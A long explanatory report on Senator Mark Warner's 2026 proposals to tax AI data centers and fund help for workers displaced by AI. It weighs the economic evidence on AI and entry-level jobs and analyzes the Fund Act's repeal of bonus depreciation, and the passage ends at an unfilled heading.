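# Mark Warner's proposal to tax data centers and help workers who lose jobs to AI

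## What Warner proposed in March 2026

In March 2026, U.S. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, suggested taxing data centers and using the money to help people through the job losses he expects from artificial intelligence (AI). Data centers are buildings full of computers that store and process data for others to use over a network, and they run the AI models behind chatbots. Warner's suggestion was at first only a few remarks to a reporter. By July he had a bill, but it would withdraw a tax break from certain data centers instead of charging them a new tax.

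Warner co-founded the company that became Nextel, a mobile phone carrier, before serving as governor of Virginia from 2002 to 2006, according to PBS's *Democrat Mark Warner wins third term in Virginia*. He is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the spy agencies, and much of what he says about AI concerns China. On November 3, 2026, he won a fourth term, which he says will be his last (Pope 2026, *Warner wins handily in what he says will be his last term*).

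### Virginia and its data centers

Northern Virginia, especially Loudoun County, has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. The Franklin News-Post attributes this to the state's telecommunications infrastructure, tax breaks, workforce, and officials who welcomed the industry. The newspaper counts 451 data centers, while Warner's office reported in June that there were more than 600 in Virginia and more than 4,300 nationwide, according to Fredericksburg Free Press' *U.S. Sen. Warner* (2026). The newspaper's count includes only centers now operating, which may explain part of the gap.

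Much of the dispute with residents over data centers is about electricity. A typical AI-focused data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026). If the extra demand exceeds the supply of power, it can raise the price for everyone on the grid. Other customers' bills can also rise because data centers require new power lines and equipment, and utilities often spread that cost over all their customers.

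Customers of PJM, the grid that serves 67 million people in Virginia, 12 other states and Washington, D.C., have paid or will pay over $21 billion in capacity costs because of data centers, according to a June release from Warner's office reprinted by Capitol Releases. Capacity costs are what a grid pays power plants to stand ready for the hours of highest demand. The figure covers three auctions between July 2024 and December 2025, and is an estimate by supporters of a bill to make data centers pay more.

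People also object to data centers' water use and noise, and to the secrecy around them. County governments often sign non-disclosure agreements with developers, and Warner told Virginia reporters in July that not knowing what their local government has given up drives people "the craziest" (Belmore, 2026, *Warner unveils AI legislative package targeting data centers*). Data centers bring counties enough tax revenue that officials around Richmond still welcome them, even though residents' objections have led developers to withdraw some plans. Warner said in June that when he talked to voters in central and Northern Virginia, only gas prices came up more often than data centers.

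### The remarks of March 25

Warner spoke at the AI+DC Summit, a half-day conference that the news outlet Axios holds every year in Washington. Its sponsors in 2026 included the AI developer Anthropic. An interviewer asked him about a moratorium on data center construction as a way to ease the transition to AI. "That would be idiocy," he answered, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). He said that China would simply move faster and that the development of AI could not be reversed.

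Warner cited polling in which AI was less popular with Americans than ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, and warned that companies that failed to see how their technology frightens people would face the "pitchforks" of both left and right, according to Axios' *AI optimism collides with public fear* (2026).

In a backstage conversation published on March 26, Warner told TechCrunch, a technology news site, that communities could get their "pound of flesh" by taxing data centers. He said the money could go to such things as training nurses and teaching people to work with AI. He had also considered taxing chipmakers, AI model developers, and firms that use AI and then cut staff, but he settled on data centers because they were the "easiest" place to collect.

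Warner had first raised the idea of charging the industry about a month earlier. On February 23, at the opening of a cybersecurity company's office in Arlington, he said he wanted AI companies to help design and fund a "transition program" for students and recent graduates. He argued that if the benefits of AI did not spread, populists on both sides would "shut down that innovation," and the United States would lose its lead over China. *Sen. Warner seeks national edge on AI* (Egitto, 2026) contains the fullest version of this argument, which helps explain his March remark. Warner wants construction to continue but thinks voters may stop it, so he wants to win their consent with a tax that visibly pays for something.

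The claim that a data center tax is "easiest" is about administration, and it holds up fairly well. A data center is large, stays in one place, and has an owner and an electricity meter. Taxing firms that replace people with AI would be harder, because the government would have to establish why each firm cut each job, and it has no good record of that. In November 2025, Warner had introduced a bill to make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. A chip tax would be simpler, but it would also reach chips for other uses unless rules separated them from AI chips.

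It is harder to say whether data centers are the right place to collect the tax. Much of their work is unrelated to AI, so a tax on all of them would apply to storing hospital records as well as training chatbots. The owner of a data center doesn't necessarily bear the cost, either. Many centers rent space or computing power to others, and an owner with enough bargaining power can raise the rent to cover the tax. Warner might not mind, since some of the tax would then be paid by the AI developers he had considered taxing directly, but ordinary businesses that haven't laid anyone off would also pay some of it.

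In his remark, Warner gave no rate and did not specify the tax base, or what the tax would be measured on. A charge on electricity would affect different owners than a charge on equipment or sales. There was no bill, and it was unclear which government would impose the tax, since "communities" suggests counties and states but a senator writes federal law.

Warner also had no rule for who would benefit. In February he had talked about students and new graduates. Courses in AI skills might suit people who still have jobs, and nurse training might suit people who have lost office jobs. Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a 'hair on fire' moment* (2026) reports that in April he offered another version, in which the country might pay college freshmen to switch from business to nursing, and added that "a traditional government training program" would fail. He said he was raising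 the idea to provoke a response, so it would be unfair to treat it as his policy.

The training would go to workers anywhere in the country whose jobs AI has changed, but the people who want compensation from data centers are mostly neighbors who complain about power bills and noise. A nursing course in Ohio would not help a household in Loudoun County with its higher electricity bill. Warner has supported a separate measure for such households, the Power for the People Act, led by Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. Among other things, it would direct federal regulators to make data centers pay for local transmission upgrades that the grid would not otherwise need.

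### The moratorium that Warner opposed

Warner's "idiocy" referred to a national halt to building AI data centers, which Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed the same day. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data center from the day it became law. Centers already running could keep operating.

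The bill defines an AI data center as any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also includes any site above 20 megawatts that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or has a cooling system that brings liquid to the hardware. Because the second test depends on how the site is built, an owner could not avoid it by saying that the computers are used for something other than AI.

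The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met three conditions and expressly lifted it:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
- Workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent job displacement and spread the companies' wealth.
- New data centers do not raise consumers' bills or harm the environment, receive no government subsidy, create union jobs, and go ahead only where the affected community can refuse them.

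Supporters of a moratorium say the country needs the time. Sanders argued that Congress is far behind in understanding the technology, and at the press conference he blamed the industry's political spending for the delay, according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. Ocasio-Cortez pointed to existing harms, including higher electric bills, surveillance, and sexual deepfakes of women and children. Large technology companies had promised President Trump that month that they would supply or pay for their own power, but Sanders thought voters needed more than voluntary assurances. His office counted more than 100 local moratoriums in force and 12 states considering their own (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

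Warner's main argument against them was competition with China. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, another Democrat, also said he refused to help hand China the lead. The bill partly addresses this objection. It would ban exports of computing hardware for AI to any country without comparable safeguards, so that those countries could not use American chips to get ahead while construction stopped in the United States. The ban could slow China's progress, but its effect would depend on how much China needs American hardware, because it would not cover chips that China makes for itself.

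The bill cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to slowing down, but both men made that conditional on other countries slowing down too, which is close to Warner's point.

Warner also argued, more clearly in an April interview, that halting construction would not solve the problem because AI tools are already available. This argument has some merit on jobs, since existing centers would keep running models that employers can already use. A supporter of the bill could reply that it aims to slow the pace of change, and that the next generation of models needs data centers that have not been built yet. In the same interview, Warner said he probably should not have used the word "idiocy," but he kept his view.

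The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, also objected, saying a moratorium would limit internet capacity and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) shows the bill still in the Senate Commerce Committee, with Sanders as its only sponsor. Ocasio-Cortez did not introduce the House version until June 24, when she had nine cosponsors.

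The two plans overlap, since a tax on data centers that paid for worker support might well count toward the second of Sanders's conditions. They differ mainly in timing. Sanders would delay construction until the safeguards exist, which gives the industry a strong reason to accept them. Warner would give up that leverage by taxing data centers while construction continues, but the tax base would keep growing.

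### What Warner had already introduced

On March 11, two weeks before the summit, Warner and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced the Economy of the Future Commission Act, which would set up a panel to recommend laws on AI. Party leaders would appoint ten members of Congress to the panel, with the Senate majority leader and the House speaker choosing six of them, according to FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*. The panel would also include experts in AI, education, retraining and taxation, and four deputy cabinet secretaries as nonvoting members.

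The commission would publish an interim report on expected changes in employment within seven months of the bill becoming law, and final recommendations within 13. It would study subjects including retraining, unemployment insurance and tax policy, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (2026). Google, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill, but endorsing a study doesn't show that they would accept a tax.

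The bill's timetable was slow given Warner's own warnings. Even if Congress had passed it the day he introduced it, the final report would not have arrived until April 2027, and he was telling audiences that unemployment among new graduates would more than triple before 2028. That may be why, in March, he proposed taxing data centers without waiting for a commission to recommend whom to tax.

His other relevant bill, the Investing in American Workers Act of December 2025, would give employers a tax credit for training their staff toward recognized credentials. The credit would cost the Treasury money without providing a way to raise it. Because it goes to employers for training their staff, people who had just lost their jobs would have to find new ones before they could benefit. The data center tax proposal was vague, but it did suggest a source of money and help for people who had lost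 their jobs.

On April 30, Warner and Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, introduced a bill to collect federal data on how AI is changing employment. On June 2, Warner's office announced his support for the Power for the People Act, and on June 4 he told reporters that a comprehensive data center bill would come soon. On July 21, he introduced the National Workforce Transition Fund Act (the Fund Act), which would fund worker programs through a tax change, and the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (the Disclosure Act), which covers tax breaks and the reporting of energy and water use.

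## What the evidence says about AI and job losses

Warner's case for a tax depends on AI putting many people out of work, especially new graduates. In March 2026 he said that about 9 percent of recent college graduates were unemployed and that he expected the figure to reach 30 percent, according to Big Technology's *Senator Mark Warner on AI's Risks*. He also said employers had told him that one law firm had stopped hiring first-year associates until it could see how AI turned out, a midsized firm had cut its back office from 23 people to three, and some well-known firms were halving their internships or ending them.

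So far, employers seem to be hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can partly do, but there is no sign of widespread layoffs. Economists disagree about how much of the decline in hiring is due to AI.

### Checking the numbers

Warner's 9 percent may come from the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which put unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 with a bachelor's degree at 9.7 percent in September 2025, up from 6.8 percent a year earlier, according to HR Dive. The New York Fed, part of the U.S. central bank, reported a much lower rate of 5.7 percent for graduates aged 22 to 27 in the last quarter of 2025, its newest figure when Warner spoke.

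Part of the difference is age, since the BLS group includes more people who have just left college. The season probably matters too. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year. A September figure may still include some of that increase.

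The New York Fed's unemployment rate for college graduates has fallen since Warner spoke, to 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (*College graduate unemployment eases*, 2026). It is still above the March 2019 rate of 3.6 percent. But it would have to rise almost sixfold to reach 30 percent, and nothing in the data looks like the start of that. Warner was making a forecast, though, and AI is improving quickly enough that past data can't rule it out. In July he predicted significant white-collar job losses within two to five years, as Belmore reported.

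His stories about individual firms are plausible, but they can't show how common such cuts are. It's also hard to know whether AI did the work of the 20 people who left the back office or the firm sent some of it to a contractor.

TechCrunch, in its article on Warner's "pound of flesh" remark, reported that entry-level job postings in the United States had fallen 35 percent since 2023. The figure appears to come from *Is AI responsible for the rise in entry-level unemployment?* (2025) by Revelio Labs, a company that analyzes workforce data. Revelio counted only entry-level jobs that typically require at least some college, and it published the result in August 2025, more than seven months before Warner spoke.

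Revelio's breakdown suggests that AI explains only part of the fall. Postings fell by over 40 percent for entry-level jobs with high exposure to AI, meaning that AI could perform a large share of the work, but they also fell by 33 percent for those with low exposure. Postings for more senior jobs fell by 27 percent where exposure was high and 16 percent where it was low, a wider gap than for entry-level jobs. Revelio found the pattern one would expect if AI replaced beginners only after adjusting for industry and general trends. After those adjustments, a 10-point increase in exposure was associated with 11 percent fewer entry-level postings and 7 percent more senior ones.

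### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best evidence for Warner's view comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, a payroll company. They followed the same set of firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks were to automation by AI models like the one behind ChatGPT.

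Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups, it grew about 10 percent. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

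Total employment among young workers fell 1.9 percent, not 19 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in more exposed jobs. Among workers of all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent across the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

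They also found that the gap came from hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, but employers hired fewer young people into those jobs. This matters for Warner's plan because a program for laid-off workers would miss graduates who never got a first job.

Records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, provide the clearest sign that AI is involved. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, while employment is flat or rising in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. A general hiring slump would not obviously cause this difference.

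The economists discuss the study's weaknesses at length. Their sample contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP data. In a large Census Bureau survey, the gap was only about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, so the decline in office work is probably real. But the decline may be much smaller in the economy as a whole, and some young workers may have moved to small firms that ADP rarely covers.

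Education is another problem, since exposed occupations employ more college graduates. By June 2026 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 18 points, but it shrank to 9 when the economists adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. If graduates are struggling because the pandemic damaged their schooling, the smaller number is closer to AI's effect. But if they are struggling because AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of that effect.

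### A job market that still looks stable

National statistics show little sign of the disruption that Warner fears. Big Technology cited an unemployment rate of 4.4 percent in March, and by November 2026 the rate was 4.0 percent, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026).

The November report also showed that employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and revisions took 78,000 jobs off the totals for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment fell partly because about 178,000 people left the labor force, since the official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The labor force has shrunk by 1 million people in a year. Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics thought the economy was running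 out of available workers. AI may have discouraged some of the people who left, but retirement and lower immigration can also shrink a labor force, and the monthly totals don't show how much each contributed.

If AI were causing mass layoffs, unemployment should be rising fastest among workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. Between 2022 and 2026, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by three Stanford researchers, including a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

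Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale looked instead at whether the mix of occupations was changing. They found a broadly stable labor market over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The mix was changing a little faster than in earlier periods, but the faster change began before AI was common at work (Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*). This method would detect the collapse of a large occupation, but it could easily miss accounting firms that keep their senior staff and stop hiring juniors, because the total number of accountants would fall slowly.

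In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked data on workers' use of AI to their employers. SIEPR's researchers report that AI had changed how people spent their time at work but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. This is good evidence about workers who use AI in their jobs, but it may be weaker evidence about people who were never hired, and the results may not apply to the United States.

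Fairlie and Wu studied recent graduates, the group Warner talks about most. They used data through August 2026 from the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, so they could see how that year's graduates did in their first summer. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

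A monthly survey includes few recent graduates, so random variation could hide a modest effect. But the result is still hard to reconcile with a rate rising toward 30 percent.

It is easier to reconcile with the payroll study. If a graduate who can't find work as a programmer takes a warehouse job, employment in exposed occupations is lower than it would have been, but the graduate isn't unemployed. The New York Fed found 42.5 percent of graduates in occupations that don't usually require a degree, although that share was the same in late 2025. So the main harm to young people might be worse jobs, which the unemployment rate doesn't measure.

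Freelance work may show the effects sooner, since clients can stop buying it without laying anyone off. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings 5.2 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Other research covered in the report found that demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose 24 percent.

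### Why the cause is hard to establish

The slowdown in hiring coincided with several other economic changes. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, and many technology firms had already hired too many people during the pandemic.

Several researchers have found that the decline started too early for AI to have caused it. Frank and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that gaps in LinkedIn profiles began opening up before late 2022. Harvard economist David Deming puts the start of the fall in junior hiring about six months before ChatGPT's release, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

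In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), three New York Fed researchers found the same early start in job postings. The gap in postings between occupations more and less exposed to AI stopped growing after 2023, when AI was spreading quickly. Within highly exposed occupations, postings for junior and senior jobs moved roughly together. The researchers concluded that AI may have contributed to the hiring slowdown but was "not the main driver."

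That conflicts with Revelio's finding that exposure hurts mainly entry-level jobs. The two analyses use different postings and different measures of exposure, so it's hard to say which is right. Postings are also an imperfect record of hiring. Firms fill some jobs without advertising them and advertise others they have little intention of filling. Postings omit jobs that managers decide not to create because AI can do the work.

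Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a fairly good reply on timing. Occupations exposed to AI boomed early in the pandemic and then fell back, returning by November 2022 to about their relative position in 2018 and 2019. A correction from the boom should have stopped there, but young workers in these occupations kept falling behind for more than three years, even after interest rates stabilized and then declined. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also made almost no difference to the result.

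The reply is more convincing for recent years than for 2022. SIEPR's researchers note that after Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls to an earlier version of the study, the decline among entry-level workers was not notable until 2024. By then, AI models were much better and more firms were using them. So interest rates and overhiring may explain much of the initial slowdown, and AI may have contributed more later.

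Deming suspects remote work is the cause, because it's harder to train beginners from a distance. Another New York Fed study supports him. Unemployment among college graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1 percent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 percent in 2022–2025 (CBS News), and remote work could explain 64 percent of that increase, according to The Daily Upside's *Don’t blame AI for youth unemployment*. But the increase was small, and the finding doesn't explain the payroll gap. In the ADP data, young workers in exposed occupations fell behind even where the work can't be done from home.

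Another, simpler explanation is that employers are hiring fewer people of every kind. Hiring is low across industries, which hurts people looking for a first job more than people who already have one, according to *Class of 2026*, an analysis by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank. EPI also found that unemployment had risen for young workers without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. I think this explanation is right about the job market as a whole, but it doesn't rule out an extra effect from AI in jobs like programming and customer service.

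If economists with millions of payroll records can't determine whether AI is causing job losses, a worker who has just lost a job has little chance of proving that AI was the cause. The Fund Act would not require workers to prove this.

### What employers say about layoffs

Companies increasingly blame AI for layoffs. By June 2026, Outlook Business was reporting that AI had become the leading reason for job cuts. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says in a statement released by Senator Mark Warner's office that more than 100,000 Americans have lost their jobs in AI-driven layoffs.

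Such totals depend on employers explaining their layoffs accurately. A company may tell investors that AI has made it more efficient rather than admit that it hired too many people. SIEPR's researchers think some firms are cutting staff to free up money for AI investments, which would make AI a cause of the layoffs even if it can't do the workers' jobs. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs. He has an interest in AI not being blamed, although Dario Amodei, whose company also sells AI, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

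Surveys show less effect on jobs than the announcements suggest. Only 5 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. In an Atlanta Fed survey, 80 percent of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity. Human resources executives say AI is leading companies to combine roles and avoid hiring more than to lay off workers, which fits the payroll data. AI may still be causing some layoffs. A study of unemployment insurance claims in California found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

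Firms that bought AI tools increased employment by 10 percent over the next two years, according to another study in SIEPR's review. I think this is weak evidence that the tools led to more hiring, since firms that are already growing are more likely to have money for new software.

### Warner's bills to collect better data

Warner has proposed two bills to fill some of these gaps. One, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which he introduced in November 2025 with Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, would require major companies and federal agencies to report layoffs related to AI. The Department of Labor would compile the results into a public report.

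Mandatory reports would be more complete than press releases, but companies would still have to decide which layoffs were due to AI. A firm that replaced ten people after buying new software and losing a big customer could honestly give either reason. Companies that now mention AI to impress investors might also stop if the claim went into a government report that could be used to justify taxing them.

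The second bill, introduced with Ted Budd in April 2026, relies on voluntary reporting. Under the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), AI companies and their large customers could give the Department of Labor combined, anonymous data on how people use AI. The data would cover the kinds of tasks people use it for, their locations and age ranges, and how usage changes over time. The department would publish the results in an online database and report to Congress every year.

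Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Brynjolfsson support the bill. Its requirements for the companies are light. They could decline to take part, federal agencies could not hold that against them, and anything they submitted would have to be at least 91 days old. The findings at the start of the bill are also much milder than Warner's statements in interviews. According to the findings, AI's most immediate effects come through changes to tasks, skills and workflows "rather than through the wholesale elimination of occupations."

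Usage data could show that people are handing more accounting tasks to AI, for example, but not whether accounting firms are hiring fewer people as a result. To find that out, researchers would have to combine the usage data with employment records, as Brynjolfsson and his coauthors did with the Claude data.

A short provision near the end of the bill may be its most useful part for understanding how AI affects young workers. It would set up a working group to improve public employment data that combine age and occupation. National surveys include too few young people in each occupation to give reliable answers, which is why much of the debate depends on one payroll company's records.

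In July, Warner also asked the BLS to count positions that employers never offer because of automation, and said he expected much of the change to happen there. The payroll evidence suggests he's right. These positions would be hard to count because employers would have to report jobs that never existed, but better figures on hiring by age and occupation would at least show where entry-level jobs were disappearing.

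## How the Fund Act would tax AI data centers

The Fund Act would raise money by taking away a deduction that companies now claim when they buy equipment for AI data centers. Under section 3 of the U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), the Treasury would estimate each year how much extra income tax this raised. It would move that amount into a new account for worker programs, the National Workforce Transition Fund (the Fund).

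The deduction is bonus depreciation, which lets a business subtract the whole cost of equipment from its taxable income in the first year. Without it, owners of AI data centers could still deduct the full cost, but over six tax years. The change would mostly delay deductions, so it would cost a company much less overall than the increase in its first tax bill.

### Depreciation and the 2025 law

A company pays income tax on its profit, which is its sales minus its costs. It generally deducts wages and electricity right away. Equipment loses value gradually, so the usual rule spreads the deduction over several years. The IRS's *How To Depreciate Property* (2024) calls this yearly deduction depreciation.

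The depreciation schedule depends on the type of property. Companies deduct the cost of computers over five years, office furniture over seven, and most business buildings over 39, according to Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation (2025). Bonus depreciation replaces the schedule with a single deduction. It is available for most equipment with a schedule of 20 years or less, so it covers a data center's servers but not its building.

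A 2017 law raised the first-year deduction from 50 percent of the cost to 100 percent, then lowered it by 20 percentage points a year from 2023. It was 40 percent for 2025 and would have reached zero in 2027. The tax law often called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, permanently restored the 100 percent deduction for equipment acquired after January 19, 2025, according to IRS guidance (2026). The Joint Committee expected this to cost the Treasury $362.7 billion over ten years, across all industries.

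The Fund Act would therefore put AI data centers roughly where every business would have been in 2027 if Congress had done nothing.

Large companies would have no easy substitute. A separate rule lets small businesses immediately deduct up to $2.5 million of equipment, but the limit shrinks for a company that buys more than $4 million of equipment in a year and reaches zero at $6.5 million.

### What one purchase of servers would cost

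Suppose a profitable company buys $100 million of servers and pays the 21 percent corporate tax rate. With bonus depreciation, it deducts the full $100 million in the first year and saves $21 million in tax. Under the Fund Act, it would deduct only 20 percent in the first year and save $4.2 million, so its first-year tax would be $16.8 million higher. It would deduct the rest over the next five years.

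| Tax year | Deduction now | Deduction under the Fund Act | Change in tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $20 million | +$16.80 million |
| 2 | 0 | $32 million | −$6.72 million |
| 3 | 0 | $19.2 million | −$4.03 million |
| 4 | 0 | $11.52 million | −$2.42 million |
| 5 | 0 | $11.52 million | −$2.42 million |
| 6 | 0 | $5.76 million | −$1.21 million |
| Total | $100 million | $100 million | 0 |

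The five-year depreciation schedule extends into a sixth tax year because the standard rule treats equipment as if it arrived in the middle of the first year.

The total tax is the same, but the company loses by waiting because it could have invested the money in the meantime. At a discount rate of 8 percent a year, the $16.8 million in later savings is worth about $14.2 million in the first year. That leaves a lasting cost of about $2.6 million, or 2.6 percent of the price of the servers. The cost would be $1.4 million at 4 percent and $3.6 million at 12 percent. The Fund Act would deny the company bonus depreciation, which works like an interest-free loan of $16.8 million from the Treasury.

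The cost would be higher for a company that installs much of its equipment late in the year. If more than 40 percent is installed in the last three months, a different rule generally applies, according to the IRS. The company can then deduct only 5 percent of the cost of servers installed in those months in the first year. On $100 million of servers, the extra first-year tax would be almost $20 million, and the lasting cost would be about $3.1 million. Companies could often cross the 40 percent threshold while they are buying more servers every quarter.

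The change would at first affect profitable technology companies more than AI start-ups that are still losing money, because bonus depreciation saves no tax until a company has taxable income to deduct it from. Until then, the deduction can produce a loss that the company carries forward.

### Which data centers would lose the deduction

The bill defines an AI data center as one or more structures that house computing and network equipment and provide data storage, processing and transport. The center must contain at least one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that most AI developers use, and at least 20 percent of it must be for developing or running AI. Warner's other July bill, the Disclosure Act, would let energy-efficient centers keep the deduction, but the Fund Act has no such exception.

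The bill does not say whether the 20 percent is measured by floor space, electricity, computing time or the value of the equipment. AI servers are expensive and use a lot of power, so a site with AI on a tenth of its floor could easily pass 20 percent by electricity or equipment value. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026), in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, make the same criticism of the Disclosure Act, which has the same threshold. They had to guess what share of data centers would exceed it, and their assumptions ranged from 35 to 70 percent. The Treasury could settle the question with regulations, but companies that bought servers before then would not know what tax they owed.

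Once a center reached 20 percent, the owner would lose bonus depreciation on all the property in it, including servers that never run AI, while at 19 percent the owner would keep the deduction on everything, including the AI servers. The bill does not specify whether buildings on the same campus count together or separately. If a campus had five equal buildings and one did only AI work, counting them together would make the campus 20 percent AI, and the owner would lose the deduction on all five. If they were counted separately, the owner would lose it only on the AI building.

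The bill also has no rule for a center whose AI use changes after the company claims bonus depreciation. The company claims it in the year it starts using the equipment, but the center could go from 10 percent AI use that year to 50 percent the next. Under existing tax law, a manufacturer that deducts the cost of a new factory building at once, then switches it to another business use within ten years, generally has to count the deduction as income. Warner could add a similar rule for data centers, although owners would then have to track their AI use for years.

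The wording on chips may leave a larger gap. The bill describes a GPU as a circuit designed to speed up "image rendering, graphics processing, and parallel computation tasks." Google's tensor processing units and Amazon's Trainium chips do the calculations that AI models need, but they are not made for graphics. Under a literal reading, a data center that used only such chips would not be an AI data center. A single GPU anywhere in the building would bring it under the definition, so the gap would mainly help companies that design their own chips and control everything in the building, including some of the largest in the industry. Adding other AI chips to the definition would close the gap.

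The bill takes its broad definition of AI from a 2020 law. The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. This would probably include systems that choose which ads or videos to show, as well as chatbots.

### Leased data centers

The owner of leased property generally takes the depreciation deduction, even when the tenant maintains the property. In a shared data center, the landlord may own the cooling and power equipment while tenants own the servers. Under the Fund Act, each would lose bonus depreciation on its own property. The landlord's tax would depend on how much AI its tenants ran, which the landlord might not know. A tenant that stored only payroll records could lose bonus depreciation on its servers because other tenants ran AI.

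A separate provision of the bill applies a Treasury regulation from an older depreciation system to leased AI data centers. That regulation generally puts leased property in the category it would have if the tenant owned it. The category determines the length of the depreciation schedule, not who takes the deduction. Warner may have wanted to stop landlords from treating the equipment as part of a rental business to claim a faster schedule. The provision would probably change little for servers, since computers generally have the same schedule whatever business uses them.

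### The five-year limit

The transfers to the Fund would stop five years after the bill became law. The ban on bonus depreciation would also last five years, according to *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), but the bill is less clear. It ends "the authority provided by section 3" after five years without mentioning that section's changes to the tax code, whereas the next clause, on the worker programs, does mention the changes that section 2 makes to existing law.

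A lawyer could argue from this difference that the ban would continue and the extra tax would go to the government's general budget. The difference seems more likely to be a drafting error, since the bill elsewhere gives its own year as 2024. The bill would also require the Labor Department to recommend, in the fifth year, whether to extend, change or end the tax provisions, but that requirement leaves unclear what would happen if Congress ignored the recommendation.

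If the ban expired, a company could delay installing servers until the deduction returned. Waiting would save about 2.6 percent of their price, which would rarely justify a long delay because idle servers earn nothing and soon become outdated.

The Fund Act's start date is stricter than the one in the 2025 law. Under that law, the rules depend on when a company signed a binding contract for the equipment, so orders placed earlier stayed under the old rules. The Fund Act would apply to any equipment a company started using after the bill became law, even if the company had ordered the servers a year earlier and planned on the deduction.

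The five-year limit would also affect who ultimately paid for the programs. If the company in the example bought its servers in the fifth year and paid the extra tax before the transfers ended, the Fund would receive $16.8 million. The company would then pay $16.8 million less in tax over the following years, after the transfers had stopped, so the general budget would bear the loss. For servers bought in the first year, most of the later reductions would come while the transfers were still running and would make them smaller. Some of the Fund's money would therefore be tax that the government would have collected later anyway.

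Calculating the transfers would be difficult. Companies don't report which types of property they claim bonus depreciation for, according to the Joint Committee. The Treasury would need new reporting from data center owners or would have to estimate how much of their equipment was in AI data centers. Either way, it would compare the owners' actual taxes with what they would have paid under a rule that no longer applied to them.

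### Is bonus depreciation a subsidy?

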